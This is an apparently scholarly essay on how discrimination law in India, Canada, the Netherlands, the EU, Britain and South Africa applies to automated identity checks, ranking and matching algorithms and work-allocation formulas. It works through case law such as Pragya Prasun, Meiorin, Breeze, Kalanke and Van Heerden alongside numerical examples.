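In July 2023, Pragya Prasun, an Indian woman who survived an acid attack, went to an ICICI Bank branch to open an account. NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC* reports that staff insisted she blink for the camera, which her injuries left her unable to do. She found the fault in the bank's identity check in one visit, whereas Zaid Kimmie needed seven years of records to show a disparity at the South African medical schemes.

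Indian anti-money-laundering law requires banks to verify their customers' identities, a process called "know your customer" or KYC. The digital version compares a live photograph with an identity document. Because a fraudster could hold up a picture of somebody else, many systems add a liveness check, which requires the customer to make a movement that a picture cannot, such as blinking.

Prasun and other survivors petitioned the Supreme Court in 2024, and Amar Jain, a blind lawyer, followed in 2025. The Court's *Pragya Prasun and Others v. Union of India and Others* (2025) lists the steps they objected to, including taking a selfie, reading a random code off a screen and entering a password within 30 seconds. Indians need digital KYC for bank accounts, SIM cards, pensions and some state benefits.

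No single replacement for blinking would work for everyone. A survivor with damaged eyelids can usually answer a spoken question. A blind man may blink easily but cannot see whether his face is in the frame. Spoken instructions would help him but exclude a deaf customer. The official procedure also made it harder for another person to help, because it allows nobody else in the frame. Jain asked the court to address another rule, under which banks reject an applicant if someone prompts him.

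The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, replied that its rules had never required blinking and that bank officials could ask varied questions instead. If so, banks had treated one way of meeting the rule as the only way. The Reserve Bank added that it could not change the procedure because the government had set it.

### The duty to adapt

Every customer had to pass the same check, which is all that formal equality requires. On 30 April 2025 the court nevertheless held that the check breached Articles 14, 15 and 21 of the constitution (Simte 2025, *Access Denied?*). These articles protect equality, non-discrimination and life, and Indian courts read the right to life to include dignity. Article 15 lists only religion, race, caste, sex and place of birth as grounds of discrimination, so a disability claim depends heavily on the other two articles and on legislation.

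The Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act 2016 lists acid attack victims among the people it protects. It treats refusing "reasonable accommodation" as discrimination, and defines such accommodation as necessary and appropriate adjustments that do not impose a disproportionate or undue burden. The court had connected this duty to the constitution in *Vikash Kumar* (2021), a case about a man with writer's cramp who wanted a scribe for the civil service examination. I-CONnect's *Enforcing Disability Rights* quotes the court's view that fundamental rights "will ring hollow" for disabled people without such support.

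*Pragya Prasun* applies that duty to software design. According to Mondaq's *Bridging the Digital Divide*, the court found systemic discrimination and attributed part of it to the lack of a clear definition of "liveness".

### Twenty directions and slow compliance

The court gave twenty directions to the government and its regulators. FinTech BizNews' *REs Must Involve Persons With Blindness While Designing App, Website* reproduces the direction on liveness checks, which requires the Reserve Bank to issue guidelines on alternatives to blinking. Certified professionals must audit banks' systems periodically, and banks must include blind people when they test a new app or feature. Simte also lists paper-based and offline routes, thumb impressions in place of signatures, and human assistance.

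The Supreme Court of India also ordered that rejected applications be reviewed by a human officer with the power to override the software. Prasun's visit to the branch illustrates why that power matters, because the bank staff who dealt with her in person still insisted that she blink.

The Reserve Bank of India's one-paragraph circular, *Compliance with Hon’ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (2025), instructs financial firms to take "appropriate measures" without specifying any. A more useful rule amendment, issued the same day in August 2025, added that a liveness check "shall not result in exclusion of person with special needs" and that officials must record their reasons for rejecting anyone (Reserve Bank of India, 2025). An auditor can test both requirements by trying the check with people who cannot blink and by reading the recorded reasons. But the amendment does not specify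 which alternatives a bank must offer.

The securities regulator, SEBI, relaxed its timetable. It had wanted firms to appoint an accessibility auditor by 14 December 2025, but instead accepted a readiness report on each app and website by 31 March 2026, according to Taxmann's *SEBI Mandates Accessibility Readiness Reporting for Digital Platforms* (2025). Wider reform has been slow too. In November 2024 the court ordered the government to write mandatory accessibility rules for public places and services, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Tells Centre to Plug Gaps in Disability Accessibility Rules* (2026). *SC tells Centre to discuss disability act with experts* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that the government had still not finalised them in late July 2026.

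On 16 November 2026, more than eighteen months after the judgment, Jain returned to court and said that blind people still had no workable way to complete face authentication for Aadhaar, the national identity number, without help. Mohanty (2026), in *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication*, reports that the judges threatened the government and the authority that runs Aadhaar with contempt proceedings unless they provided a detailed response and a fixed timeline. Others have had to bring their own cases. Bakshi (2026), in *NEET-UG*, describes a disabled candidate for the medical entrance examination who asked the court for another way to verify identity.

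### An average that hides a total failure

In *Bridges*, the missing evidence was a comparison of error rates between groups. Such a comparison may not reveal the problem in *Pragya Prasun* at all. Suppose a million people attempt a check that requires blinking. Of these, 50,000 are disabled, including 2,000 who cannot blink. Those who can blink pass 98% of the time.

| | People | Passed | Pass rate |
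|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 950,000 | 931,000 | 98% |
| Disabled, able to blink | 48,000 | 47,040 | 98% |
| Disabled, unable to blink | 2,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All disabled people | 50,000 | 47,040 | 94% |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 978,040 | 97.8% |

Disabled people as a whole pass at 96% of the rate of everyone else, well above the American four-fifths threshold. If the supplier improves the software's handling of poor lighting and the 98% pass rate rises to 99%, about 10,000 more people will pass, but all 2,000 will still fail.

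A larger trial is an inefficient way to find such faults. A random sample of 1,000 users has about a one-in-seven chance of including nobody who cannot blink, whereas a single tester who cannot blink would find the fault within a minute. The direction to involve blind people in testing is therefore one of the most practical of the twenty, though banks should also recruit people with other disabilities.

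The remedy is also different, because a bank must give the 2,000 another way to prove who they are, and raising a pass rate does not meet that duty. The bank can still require proof. In *Grismer* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of a man who had lost most of his left-side peripheral vision. British Columbia had refused him a driving licence without testing his driving. The court held that he was entitled to an individual assessment, but not that he was entitled to a licence.

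### Meiorin and the 11-minute run

Earlier in 1999 the same court had decided the leading case on how far employers must adapt their standards. Tawney Meiorin fought forest fires in British Columbia for three years, and her supervisors were satisfied with her work. In 1994 the provincial government required her to pass new fitness tests, including a 2.5-kilometre run in 11 minutes. After four attempts she was still 49.4 seconds too slow, and the government laid her off.

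The Supreme Court of Canada's *British Columbia (Public Service Employee Relations Commission) v. BCGSEU* (1999), usually called *Meiorin*, records that 65% to 70% of male applicants passed the tests at the first attempt but only 35% of women did. With training, most men could reach the aerobic standard and most women could not. This was enough to establish discrimination, unless the government could justify the standard. The court set out what an employer must prove:

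1. It adopted the standard for a purpose rationally connected to the job.
2. It honestly believed that the standard was necessary for that purpose.
3. The standard is reasonably necessary, which means that the employer cannot accommodate people like the claimant without undue hardship.

The government met the first two conditions, since firefighters need to be fit and it had hired university researchers partly to find a non-discriminatory test. It failed the third because the researchers measured people doing the job, turned their average fitness into a minimum, and did not analyse women separately. If fitness is spread evenly around the average, that minimum would fail half of the people already doing the job. The researchers' follow-up study covered 77 men and two women, and the court saw no evidence that the government had acted on their advice to study the effect on women.

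An employer that trains a hiring model on its current staff can make the same mistake. The model learns what those employees have in common, which may include traits the job does not require. The employer then uses resemblance to current staff as a minimum qualification.

Before *Meiorin*, a Canadian employer could often keep a neutral standard as long as it tried to make exceptions for the people it harmed. The court objected that this left the standard unexamined, and held that employers "must build conceptions of equality into workplace standards". The Canadian Human Rights Commission explains that each person is then assessed on their own abilities rather than on presumed characteristics of their group. By the same reasoning, a bank would design its identity check to accept several ways of proving that a customer is a live person, rather than require blinking and make exceptions for people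 who can't.

A lower court had warned that an easier run for women would be "reverse discrimination" against men. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed, because a different standard can still identify women who do the job safely. It also found that testing Meiorin individually did not excuse the government, because the test held her to an unjustified standard. By the same reasoning, an employer could not defend a hiring model just because it scores each applicant individually.

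### Nitisha and the wrong moment to measure

*Lt Col Nitisha v Union of India* (2021) brought Canadian reasoning on indirect discrimination into Indian law, again in a case about a fitness standard. Until the Supreme Court intervened in 2020, most branches of the Indian army offered permanent careers only to men. The army then required women with many years of service, some of them in their forties, to meet the medical standard that men had faced at about 25 to 30.

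The court adopted the two-step test from *Fraser* and found indirect discrimination. It left the medical standard in place but told the army to apply it to each woman's health as it was in her fifth or tenth year of service, when the army would have assessed a man.

The army had also relied on old performance reports, which senior officers had less reason to grade carefully because the women had no prospect of a permanent career at the time. A model trained on those reports would reproduce the problem even if its developer removed sex from the data.

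### What these cases would require of a model

A system that checks identity or ability should offer everyone at least one other way to prove the same thing. Some people who need the alternative will not want to declare a disability to a machine, and others have no legally recognised disability. Simte points out, for example, that iris scanners can fail on older people and that manual labour wears away fingerprints.

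The system also has to recognise when someone cannot complete a step. A "verification failed" result does not distinguish someone who cannot blink from someone holding up a photograph. A workable requirement is that after two failures at the same step, the system stops repeating the instruction, offers a different step and records the attempt as incomplete rather than as suspected fraud. The deployer should also count people who give up, because its figures for rejected applications will not include them.

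If the alternatives fail, the system should pass the case to a person with authority to accept other evidence. This fallback does not excuse an inaccessible design. Jain told the court that blind people lose privacy and independence when they have to rely on others, and the judges want an Aadhaar check that blind people can complete on their own.

An auditor could ask how many people switched routes, how many reached an official, how long each route took and how many people were verified in the end. The time matters because an alternative that takes three weeks is a poor substitute for a three-minute check.

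### When cost becomes undue hardship

The word "undue" means that an employer must accept some hardship. The factors in *Meiorin* include financial cost, how easily the employer can rearrange staff and facilities, and serious interference with other employees' rights. British Columbia offered no evidence of cost and only impressionistic evidence of danger. It also argued that keeping Meiorin would damage morale, but the court refused to let colleagues' attitudes decide the case.

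If an official at the bank with a million checks spends 20 minutes with each of the 2,000 people who cannot blink, that takes 667 hours, about a third of one employee's working year. Even if all 21,960 people who fail ask for an official, the bank needs fewer than four full-time staff, which a large bank could hardly call an undue burden. A small lender might reasonably say that it cannot afford to rebuild software it bought from a supplier, but it can still let an employee inspect a passport.

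Fraud is a more serious objection, because criminals can also use an alternative route and will look for the weakest one. In the first eight months of 2026, India recorded 21,928 complaints of "digital arrest" fraud, in which callers pose as police officers and frighten people into paying. Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026) reports that the fraud involved more than ₹647 crore (₹6.47 billion) and that the Reserve Bank was due to issue revised KYC guidelines by 30 November. If banks become liable for such losses, they will have a reason to turn away anyone whose identity is harder to confirm.

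Under the reasoning in *Meiorin*, a bank that refused an alternative to blinking because of fraud would need evidence that the alternative lets in more fraud and that extra safeguards, such as a second document, would not solve the problem. The best evidence would be fraud rates for each method, which a bank can collect only if it has tried more than one.

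## Netherlands: a dating app that wanted to correct its matching algorithm

Breeze, a Dutch dating app, asked for permission to change its matching algorithm, which seemed to show dark-skinned users less often than others. Breeze needed an answer because raising these users' chances of being shown on the basis of their skin colour or origin might itself count as discrimination. In September 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which later ruled on Facebook's job advertisements, told Breeze that it was allowed, and required, to correct the effect.

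Employers face the same question when they adjust a model's scores. Raising women's scores may correct an error or give women a preference, and EU law treats preferences much more strictly than corrections.

### What Breeze suspected

Breeze had about 30,000 active users a month. It shows each of them only a handful of profiles a day, as *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains. If two users like each other, the app has them pick a bar or restaurant for a date and charges them for the match. Breeze users can't keep rejecting suggestions until they find someone they like, as people can on most dating apps, so hardly anyone will see a person whom the algorithm ranks low.

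The algorithm estimates how likely two people are to match, using the text of their profiles and users' past likes. It has no access to photographs, and Breeze does not ask about ethnicity. Breeze told the Institute that the algorithm is self-learning and that the company does not know exactly how it calculates the match percentage.

Some Breeze users said in a survey that their suggestions lacked ethnic diversity. When the company checked, it concluded that the app was probably showing dark-skinned users' profiles less often. To explain this, Breeze assumed that people often prefer to date within their own ethnic group. Because most of its users are light-skinned, dark-skinned users would then have lower match percentages, and the algorithm favours profiles with high ones. Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI* quotes the company's analyst Thomas Crul, who suspected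 that the algorithm "reinforces human prejudices".

As with Facebook's job advertisements, a small difference in preferences can have a large effect on who gets seen. Suppose the app has 100 people it could show to a user, 20 of them dark-skinned. The predicted chance of a like averages 10% for those 20 and 12% for the other 80, with a standard deviation of two percentage points within each group. If the app shows only the five people with the highest predictions, dark-skinned people will get about 2% of the places, although they make up 20% of the pool.

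### The Institute's two answers

Users may choose their dates by ethnicity, because discrimination law does not govern that choice. But Breeze provides a service, and the Dutch Equal Treatment Act forbids companies from discriminating in access to services. The Institute interpreted "access" broadly, so dark-skinned people have less access to an app if it works much worse for them.

The Institute found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no data that stated anyone's ethnicity or skin colour. It did find indirect discrimination, since a neutral algorithm put dark-skinned users at a disadvantage. It then answered Breeze's questions:

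1. May Breeze adapt the algorithm to promote diversity? It must, because it had offered no justification for the disadvantage.
2. How far may Breeze go in raising dark-skinned users' chances of a match? Measures that prevent the discriminatory effect give these users a more equal position rather than a privileged one, so the rules on preferential treatment do not apply.

The factual basis for this was thin. The Institute accepted Breeze's assumptions without citing any research, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that showing the app disadvantages dark-skinned users would require a statistical analysis. They still find the assumptions plausible, because studies of online dating in the United States and Europe report similar preferences.

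The Institute also never decided whether Breeze could have justified the disadvantage. Breeze had little reason to defend its algorithm, since it was asking how to fix it. It might have had a decent case, because arranging dates is probably a legitimate aim and the algorithm presumably produces more matches than random suggestions would. It would have been harder to show that no other workable algorithm does this with less harm. If Breeze had justified the disadvantage, it would have had no duty to correct it, though the Institute thought the law allowed a correction either way. The decision is advisory, like the later one on Meta.

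In the example of the 100 people, Breeze could show people in proportion to their predicted likes instead of always showing the top five. Dark-skinned people would then get about 17% of the places, compared with 20% if Breeze showed everyone equally often. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Breeze had asked about recommending dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as everyone else, so the Institute's answer seems to cover the whole rise to 20%. Above 20%, dark-skinned users would have an advantage over others, and Breeze could no longer call the result a more equal position.

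Weerts and colleagues describe the ruling slightly differently, as a duty to ensure that match predictions do not become less accurate for these users. That would be a narrower duty. The predictions of 10% and 12% might both be perfectly accurate, and Breeze could then change the outcome only by changing the rule that selects the top five.

### When a preference is lawful

If a correction counts as preferential treatment, it must meet the EU's conditions for positive action, which the Court of Justice developed in disputes about jobs for women.

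Under a 1990 law in the German city-state of Bremen, women had priority for promotion over equally qualified men wherever they held fewer than half the posts in a pay bracket. Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glißmann competed for a section manager post in the parks department. Management proposed Kalanke, but a conciliation board judged the two equally qualified, so the post had to go to Glißmann. In *Kalanke v Bremen* (1995), the Court of Justice held that this automatic priority discriminated on grounds of sex. EU law made an exception for measures that promote equal opportunity, but the court interpreted it strictly. It said that "absolute and unconditional priority" went too far and that the Bremen law aimed at equal representation rather than equal opportunity.

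Two years later the court accepted a similar rule in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997). Equally qualified women again had priority, but the employer first had to consider whether reasons specific to an individual man tilted the balance in his favour. Lawyers call such an exception a saving clause.

In *Badeck* (2000), the court allowed a minimum percentage of women in academic posts that matched their share of graduates in each discipline, as long as the employer still assessed every candidate's personal situation. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that let a university appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

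An employer may therefore prefer a member of an under-represented group only when the candidates are equally qualified, and only after an individual assessment that could have favoured the other candidate. The preference must also be proportionate to the problem. EU law allows positive action as an exception to equal treatment but generally does not require it. South Africa's Constitutional Court, by contrast, treats remedial measures as part of equality itself in *Van Heerden*.

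The Dutch Institute applied the proportionality condition to a programme at Eindhoven University of Technology, which in 2019 reserved all its academic vacancies for women for a limited period. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that the Institute found the programme unlawful because it was too blunt. The university then confined it to disciplines where fewer than 35% of academics were women, and the Institute approved it. Even the revised programme seems to go further than a tie-break, since an employer that reserves a post for women does not compare them with men who might have applied.

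### The police force that declared everyone equal

No two candidates are exactly alike. Antonio Saggio, the advocate general who advised the court in *Badeck* and *Abrahamsson*, called a requirement of absolute equality a fiction. In Britain, Cheshire Police applied this flexibility much too broadly.

Section 159 of the Equality Act 2010 lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group if that candidate is "as qualified as" the other. The employer must not have a policy of routinely favouring the group, and the preference must be proportionate. In 2017 Mr Furlong, a white heterosexual man, applied to become a constable in the police force where his father was an inspector. He passed the assessment centre and the interview, but the force told him it did not have enough vacancies for everyone who had passed. It had marked interviews only as pass or fail, treated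 all who passed as equally qualified, and then preferred candidates from under-represented groups.

In *Mr M Furlong v The Chief Constable of Cheshire Police* (2019), the tribunal upheld Furlong's claim of direct discrimination on grounds of race, sex and sexual orientation. It said that describing the candidates as equal was a "fallacy", because the interviewers' own forms distinguished between them. One candidate had scored 27 out of 33, while another was hired despite getting what an interviewer called a "weak pass" and using a derogatory word for the people police deal with. The At Work Partnership notes that the force had claimed equal merit for 127 applicants, and that the ruling does not bind other tribunals. Government guidance had already advised that, if the pass mark is 70%, an employer should not normally treat candidates who score 71% and 91% as equals.

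Ethnic minorities were underrepresented in the force, making up 1.32% of its officers in 2017 compared with 3.09% of Cheshire's population. But the force had raised their share from 0.61% in 2015 with measures such as outreach and mentoring, which do not require anyone to reject a better candidate.

A later tribunal ruled against Thames Valley Police for giving a post to a sergeant, Sidhu, without letting others apply. According to Irwin Mitchell's *Positive action v positive discrimination*, the tribunal said the force could have chosen her only if she had come first or tied in a competition.

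An employer using a ranking model can easily repeat Cheshire's mistake. It might set a cut-off of 0.70, declare everyone above it suitable, and fill the posts by group. If the model scored a rejected applicant 0.95 and a successful one 0.71, the log will contain much the same evidence as the interviewers' forms.

### Three assumptions of neutrality

Weerts and colleagues argue that many fairness corrections should not be subject to these tests, because they prevent discrimination rather than grant a preference. They say that treating every correction as positive action wrongly assumes the uncorrected system was neutral, and they identify three versions of this mistake.

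The first is to assume that the data is neutral. If recruiters undervalued women, a model trained on their decisions will score women too low, just as a model trained on the Indian army's old performance reports would repeat the careless grading in them. A woman's low score then reflects other people's mistaken beliefs about her rather than her ability. Correcting the score requires some attention to sex, but the correction serves formal equality because it aims to give equally good candidates equal scores.

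The second mistake is to assume that the model is neutral. Even with sound data, a model may predict less accurately for a small group because developers usually train it to minimise overall error. Heart disease, for example, can present differently in women. A developer can give the women in the training data more weight, which may improve predictions for women without making them worse for men, and then nobody has lost anything that a court would need to protect.

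The third is to assume that decisions based on accurate predictions are neutral. Austria's employment service predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work and gave less support to those with the best and worst prospects. It called the system objective, but Sweden uses similar predictions to give extra support to those with the worst prospects. The predictions cannot determine which policy is right. On this view, an organisation that considers how each policy would affect protected groups is trying to prevent discrimination.

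The argument works best for the first two mistakes, where someone can identify and measure the error. The limits of the third argument are less clear. Weerts and colleagues accept that a decision policy that explicitly prefers one group can be positive action, but they suggest that the boundary is artificial because today's inequalities are the product of history. If an employer could cite history as the error in every case, it could describe any preference as a correction, and the limits in *Kalanke* and *Abrahamsson* would have no effect. No European court has yet ruled on the point.

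### Why some corrections work like quotas

Other scholars, including Philipp Hacker, compare fairness constraints to quotas, and Weerts and colleagues agree that many of them work like quotas. Suppose an employer wants to interview equal shares of women and men, but a larger share of the men are suitable. It could invite women who score at least 0.60 and men who score at least 0.70. A woman who scores 0.65 would then get an interview while a man with the same score would not, solely because of their sex. A developer can hide the two thresholds by building the constraint into training, but the model still has to favour some people over others with similar prospects.

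Equalising selection rates would probably be unlawful under *Abrahamsson* if the scores measure qualifications properly. It could also fail as a correction, because it removes the entire gap between the groups, and part of that gap may come from real differences in education or experience rather than bad measurement. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch Institute, adds that an employer who suspects past recruiters of prejudice still does not know which CVs they misjudged. Equalising the rates might therefore help the right people only by luck. None of the 14 data professionals she interviewed, mostly from Dutch public bodies, used these standard "debiasing" methods.

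The Institute draws a similar conclusion in *Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026), its guidance based on her report. An organisation should first find out what causes a disparity. If it can neither justify nor remedy the disparity, it must not use the algorithm.

### A score of 0.90 against a score of 0.92

Weerts and colleagues ask whether hiring a woman whom a model scores at 0.90 over a man it scores at 0.92 would be positive action. Suppose the score estimates the probability that a candidate will do the job well, and the employer raises hers to 0.93, which puts her first. Whether this is a correction depends on whether the 0.90 was wrong, and in what way.

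| What the employer has established | Her score without the error | Lifting it to 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| The training data understated her chances by 0.03 | 0.93 | Correction |
| The training data understated her chances by 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.01 correction, 0.02 preference |
| The score is accurate, and she had less access to training | 0.90 | Preference |
| Nothing, because it has too few records | Unknown | Preference, unless it finds an error |

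In the second row, the employer has found a real bias against women, but correcting it accurately would still leave the man ahead. The employer therefore needs to show that the error exists and know how large it is.

The third row is the hardest to accept under substantive equality. The woman may have missed out on training because her previous employer sent only men, and her score accurately reflects that missing training. The employer can check whether the job really needs the training. If it doesn't, the score was measuring the wrong thing. If it does, offering her the training fits EU law better than raising her score.

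The employer cannot tell from the scores which row applies, because a prejudiced rating and an accurate one look the same in a dataset. It needs a second measure of how well people work that does not depend on the managers whose ratings trained the model. For example, assessors could mark samples of employees' work without knowing who produced them. If women scored at 0.90 do as well as men scored at 0.93, that is strong evidence of an error of 0.03. If they do as well as men scored at 0.90, there is nothing to correct. Research on how the ratings came about would help explain the result.

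This test covers only people the employer hired. Women who got past a prejudiced recruiter may be unusually good, in which case the test would overstate the error for women in general. To check this, the employer could have the assessors mark work samples from a random selection of all applicants, including those it rejected. Weerts reports that some organisations find random samples expensive or hard to justify to their staff, but a work sample costs far less than hiring someone unsuitable.

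The employer is not entitled to add 0.03 to every woman's score, even if it has measured the error well. The figure is an average, and some of the women may have been rated fairly. A flat bonus also uses sex directly, and the Court of Justice ruled in *Test-Achats* (2011) that insurers could not set premiums by sex as a substitute for other factors, such as driving behaviour. Retraining the model on the blind marks is safer, since it changes each person's score according to their own work and can raise some men's scores too.

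### Whether 0.90 and 0.92 are a tie

If the employer finds no error, it may still be able to use a tie-break. Weerts and colleagues suggest that a court might accept a rule that treats candidates as equally qualified when their scores differ by no more than a small margin, such as 0.05. The employer could then prefer the woman, as long as a person first considered the man's individual circumstances and could still choose him. A system that always picked the woman would have the fault the court found in *Kalanke*.

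A difference of 0.02 is hard to verify. An employer would have to follow about 3,200 people at each score to have an 80% chance of detecting that people scored at 0.92 succeed more often than people scored at 0.90. Few employers have such records, so most could honestly say that they cannot tell these two candidates apart. Cheshire Police could not say that, because its interviewers had recorded clear differences.

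The width of the band should therefore come from the model's measured uncertainty. An employer that widens it until enough women fall inside is again treating a pass mark as equality. Bands also create a problem when there are more than two candidates. A candidate at 0.88 ties with one at 0.92, who ties with one at 0.96, but the first and the last do not tie. The employer can avoid this by comparing everyone with the highest scorer still available for each post.

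A workable requirement is that a deployer may adjust a group's scores only if it first records which error it is correcting, how it measured that error and how large the adjustment is. An auditor can then repeat the measurement and compare the error with the adjustment. If the adjustment is larger, the deployer has to defend the excess as positive action, with evidence of under-representation and a record of how someone assessed each candidate individually.

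Such checks require data on group membership, which Breeze did not have. EU privacy law bans using data on ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as a person's explicit consent. Breeze could ask users to volunteer this data, but those who do may differ from those who don't. A year after the decision, Crul announced a conference talk, *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)* (2024), on the company's attempts to audit its algorithm without violating privacy law. Until such an audit succeeds, Breeze cannot know whether dark-skinned users get 2%, 17% or 20% of the places, or whether its correction has worked.

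## South Africa: a formula for allocating work by race and sex

Unlike the EU court in *Kalanke*, South Africa's Constitutional Court regards remedial measures as part of equality rather than an exception to it. But in 2018 it struck down a government policy that allocated work among insolvency practitioners by race, sex and date of citizenship. A computer could have applied the policy's formula, so the case is a good guide to how far an organisation can automate a remedial measure.

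### Why a remedial measure is not presumed unfair

Section 9(2) of the South African constitution says that equality includes the full enjoyment of all rights and permits measures "designed to protect or advance" people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination. The leading interpretation is the Constitutional Court's decision in *Minister of Finance and Other v Van Heerden* (2004), a case about politicians' pensions.

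From 1994 to 1999 the state paid 17% of salary into the pensions of new members of parliament under 49, and 20% for older ones, who had less time to save. It paid only 10% for members who had also sat in the apartheid-era parliament, because they already belonged to a generous fund financed entirely by the public. Frederik van Heerden, a member of this last group, claimed unfair discrimination. The High Court agreed, because it thought the state had to show that it needed to give his group less to give the others more.

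The Constitutional Court reversed that decision. Under *Harksen*, courts presume that discrimination on a listed ground such as race is unfair. But Justice Moseneke, writing for the majority, reasoned that the constitution would contradict itself if it authorised remedial measures and also presumed them unfair. Judges would also end up second-guessing parliament and ministers about how to undo the effects of apartheid. Whoever defends a remedial measure must instead show three things:

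1. It targets people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination.
2. It is designed to protect or advance them.
3. It promotes equality.

A measure that meets all three conditions is not unfair discrimination. If it fails any of them and discriminates on a listed ground, the court goes back to the *Harksen* questions.

The first condition allows an imperfect fit. A few of the new members had not suffered under apartheid, and about 15 of the 146 people in van Heerden's group had received only a lump sum from the old fund. The court judged the scheme by its effect on the large majority of each group. Under the second condition, a measure needs only a reasonable likelihood of working. The state does not have to prove, as it would under the European necessity test, that nothing milder would do. But a measure that is arbitrary or shows "naked preference" fails. Under the third condition, a measure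 must not harm the people it leaves out so badly that it threatens the long-term goal of a non-racial, non-sexist society. The pension scheme lasted five years, was based on need, and left most of van Heerden's group better off than their new colleagues.

### Four, three, two, one

When someone in South Africa becomes insolvent, an official called the Master of the High Court appoints a provisional trustee to look after the assets until the creditors elect a trustee. *Minister of Justice v The SA Restructuring & Insolvency Practitioners Association* (Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa, 2016) records government figures showing that in 2013 white men received about 43% of insolvency work, black men 30%, white women 10% and black women 4%, with the remaining 13% unexplained. "Black" here covers African, coloured, Indian and Chinese people.

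In 2014 the justice minister published a policy that divided practitioners into four categories. It used a cut-off date of 27 April 1994, the day South Africa became a democracy.

| Category | Members | Appointments in each round of ten |
|---|---|---|
| A | Black women who became citizens before 27 April 1994 | 4 |
| B | Black men who became citizens before that date | 3 |
| C | White women who became citizens before that date | 2 |
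| D | All white men, and everyone else who became a citizen on or after that date | 1 |

The Master had to appoint four people from category A, then three from B, two from C and one from D, before starting again at A. Within each category the Master went down an alphabetical list and returned to the top on reaching the end.

Suppose a Master's list has 32 names, with two women in category A, six men in B, four women in C and 20 people in D. The first ten estates would go to these practitioners:

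| Estate | Category | Practitioner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Dlamini |
| 2 | A | Naidoo |
| 3 | A | Dlamini |
| 4 | A | Naidoo |
| 5 | B | Khumalo |
| 6 | B | Mokoena |
| 7 | B | Nkosi |
| 8 | C | Botha |
| 9 | C | Meyer |
| 10 | D | Adams |

After 100 estates, Dlamini and Naidoo, the two women in category A, have had 20 each. Everyone in categories B and C has had five. Half the people in category D have had one each, and the other half have had none. The formula gives category A four times as many appointments as category D, but in this example each woman in A gets 40 times as many as the average person in D.

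The Supreme Court of Appeal had noticed this effect. Black women were the smallest group of practitioners, so their turns would come up most often. The court also wondered what would happen if a handful of women in a rural district had to take 40% of the cases, since the policy made no provision for practitioners who were too busy. If an estate was complex and the next person in line was unsuitable, the Master could not skip that person, but could appoint an experienced colleague to work alongside them.

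### Why the formula failed

A court blocked the policy before it took effect. The Constitutional Court of South Africa struck it down by seven votes to three in the final ruling, *Minister of Constitutional Development v South African Restructuring and Insolvency Practitioners Association* (2018). Justice Jafta, for the majority, agreed that the industry needed to change and that change would disadvantage those whom apartheid had favoured. He objected that the formula left the Master no choice in most appointments, even if the next person in line was unsuitable.

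Jafta's main objection was to category D. A black woman born in May 1994 would have shared one appointment in ten with all the white men, although the policy was meant to help black women. The minister gave no reason for the cut-off date. Jafta noted that the apartheid government had stripped millions of black people of their citizenship by declaring them citizens of so-called independent homelands. A rule based on citizenship dates could therefore penalise people for an injustice of apartheid. He held that a remedial measure may not discriminate against members of the group it is meant to advance. The policy therefore failed the second and third *Van Heerden* conditions, and the majority also found it arbitrary and irrational.

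This defect would have grown every year. Someone born on 27 April 1994 was 19 when the policy was due to start, and few 19-year-olds could have had the degree or experience it required. By the end of 2026 the same person would be 32, and every black practitioner aged 32 or younger would be in category D.

Jafta also argued that category D would entrench the dominance of white men, because they would get most of its appointments. This argument is less convincing, since the whole category would have received 10% of the work covered by the policy, while white men alone had been getting about 43%.

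Justice Madlanga, dissenting, agreed that the cut-off date was invalid but thought the rest of the formula was sound and would have removed only the date. He saw no need for flexibility, because everyone on the list was qualified, and he thought it could let favouritism back in. White men had more experience largely because the law had kept others from getting any, and he did not want the Master to reward them for that experience. He also pointed out that the policy covered only provisional appointments. Creditors chose the trustee at the next stage, where white practitioners would go on getting most of the work.

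### Where the ratio came from

The challengers called the ratio of 4:3:2:1 a guess. The government said it had started from the state's 75% target for legal work given to disadvantaged groups, then chosen round numbers that came to 70% for black practitioners.

The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa found this inadequate because the government had no reliable count of how many practitioners belonged to each group. The court gave a hypothetical in which white men are 65% of practitioners and receive 43% of the work, while black men are 20% and receive 30%. On those figures, the average black man would already receive more than twice as much work as the average white man.

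Madlanga replied that the make-up of the profession was a product of apartheid, so a ratio based on it would preserve the imbalance. He compared the formula with each group's share of the population in 2011. Black women were 47% of the population and would get 40% of appointments, while black men were 44.1% and would get 30%. White women were 4.6% and would get 20%, and white men were 4.4% and would get up to 10%.

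Work per practitioner shows how the system treats people already in the profession, while the comparison with the population may reveal that a group never entered it. An auditor of a model that allocates work needs both figures, and a deployer that sets a target should record which one it used and why.

### Targets, quotas and the wrong population

South Africa's Employment Equity Act requires larger employers to take affirmative action for black people, women and disabled people. These employers may use numerical targets but not quotas. In two cases the Constitutional Court had to decide what distinguishes a target from a quota.

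Captain Renate Barnard, a white policewoman, twice got the highest interview score for a promotion. The second time, the next candidate, a black man, scored 7.33% lower. The national commissioner left the post unfilled because white women were already over-represented at that level and he considered the post non-critical. The Constitutional Court of South Africa upheld his decision in *South African Police Service v Solidarity obo Barnard* (2014). Barnard had accepted that the police equity plan was valid, so the majority asked mainly whether the commissioner had applied it rationally. It held that targets, unlike quotas, are flexible. The police had promoted many white women despite the targets, and Barnard later rose to lieutenant-colonel.

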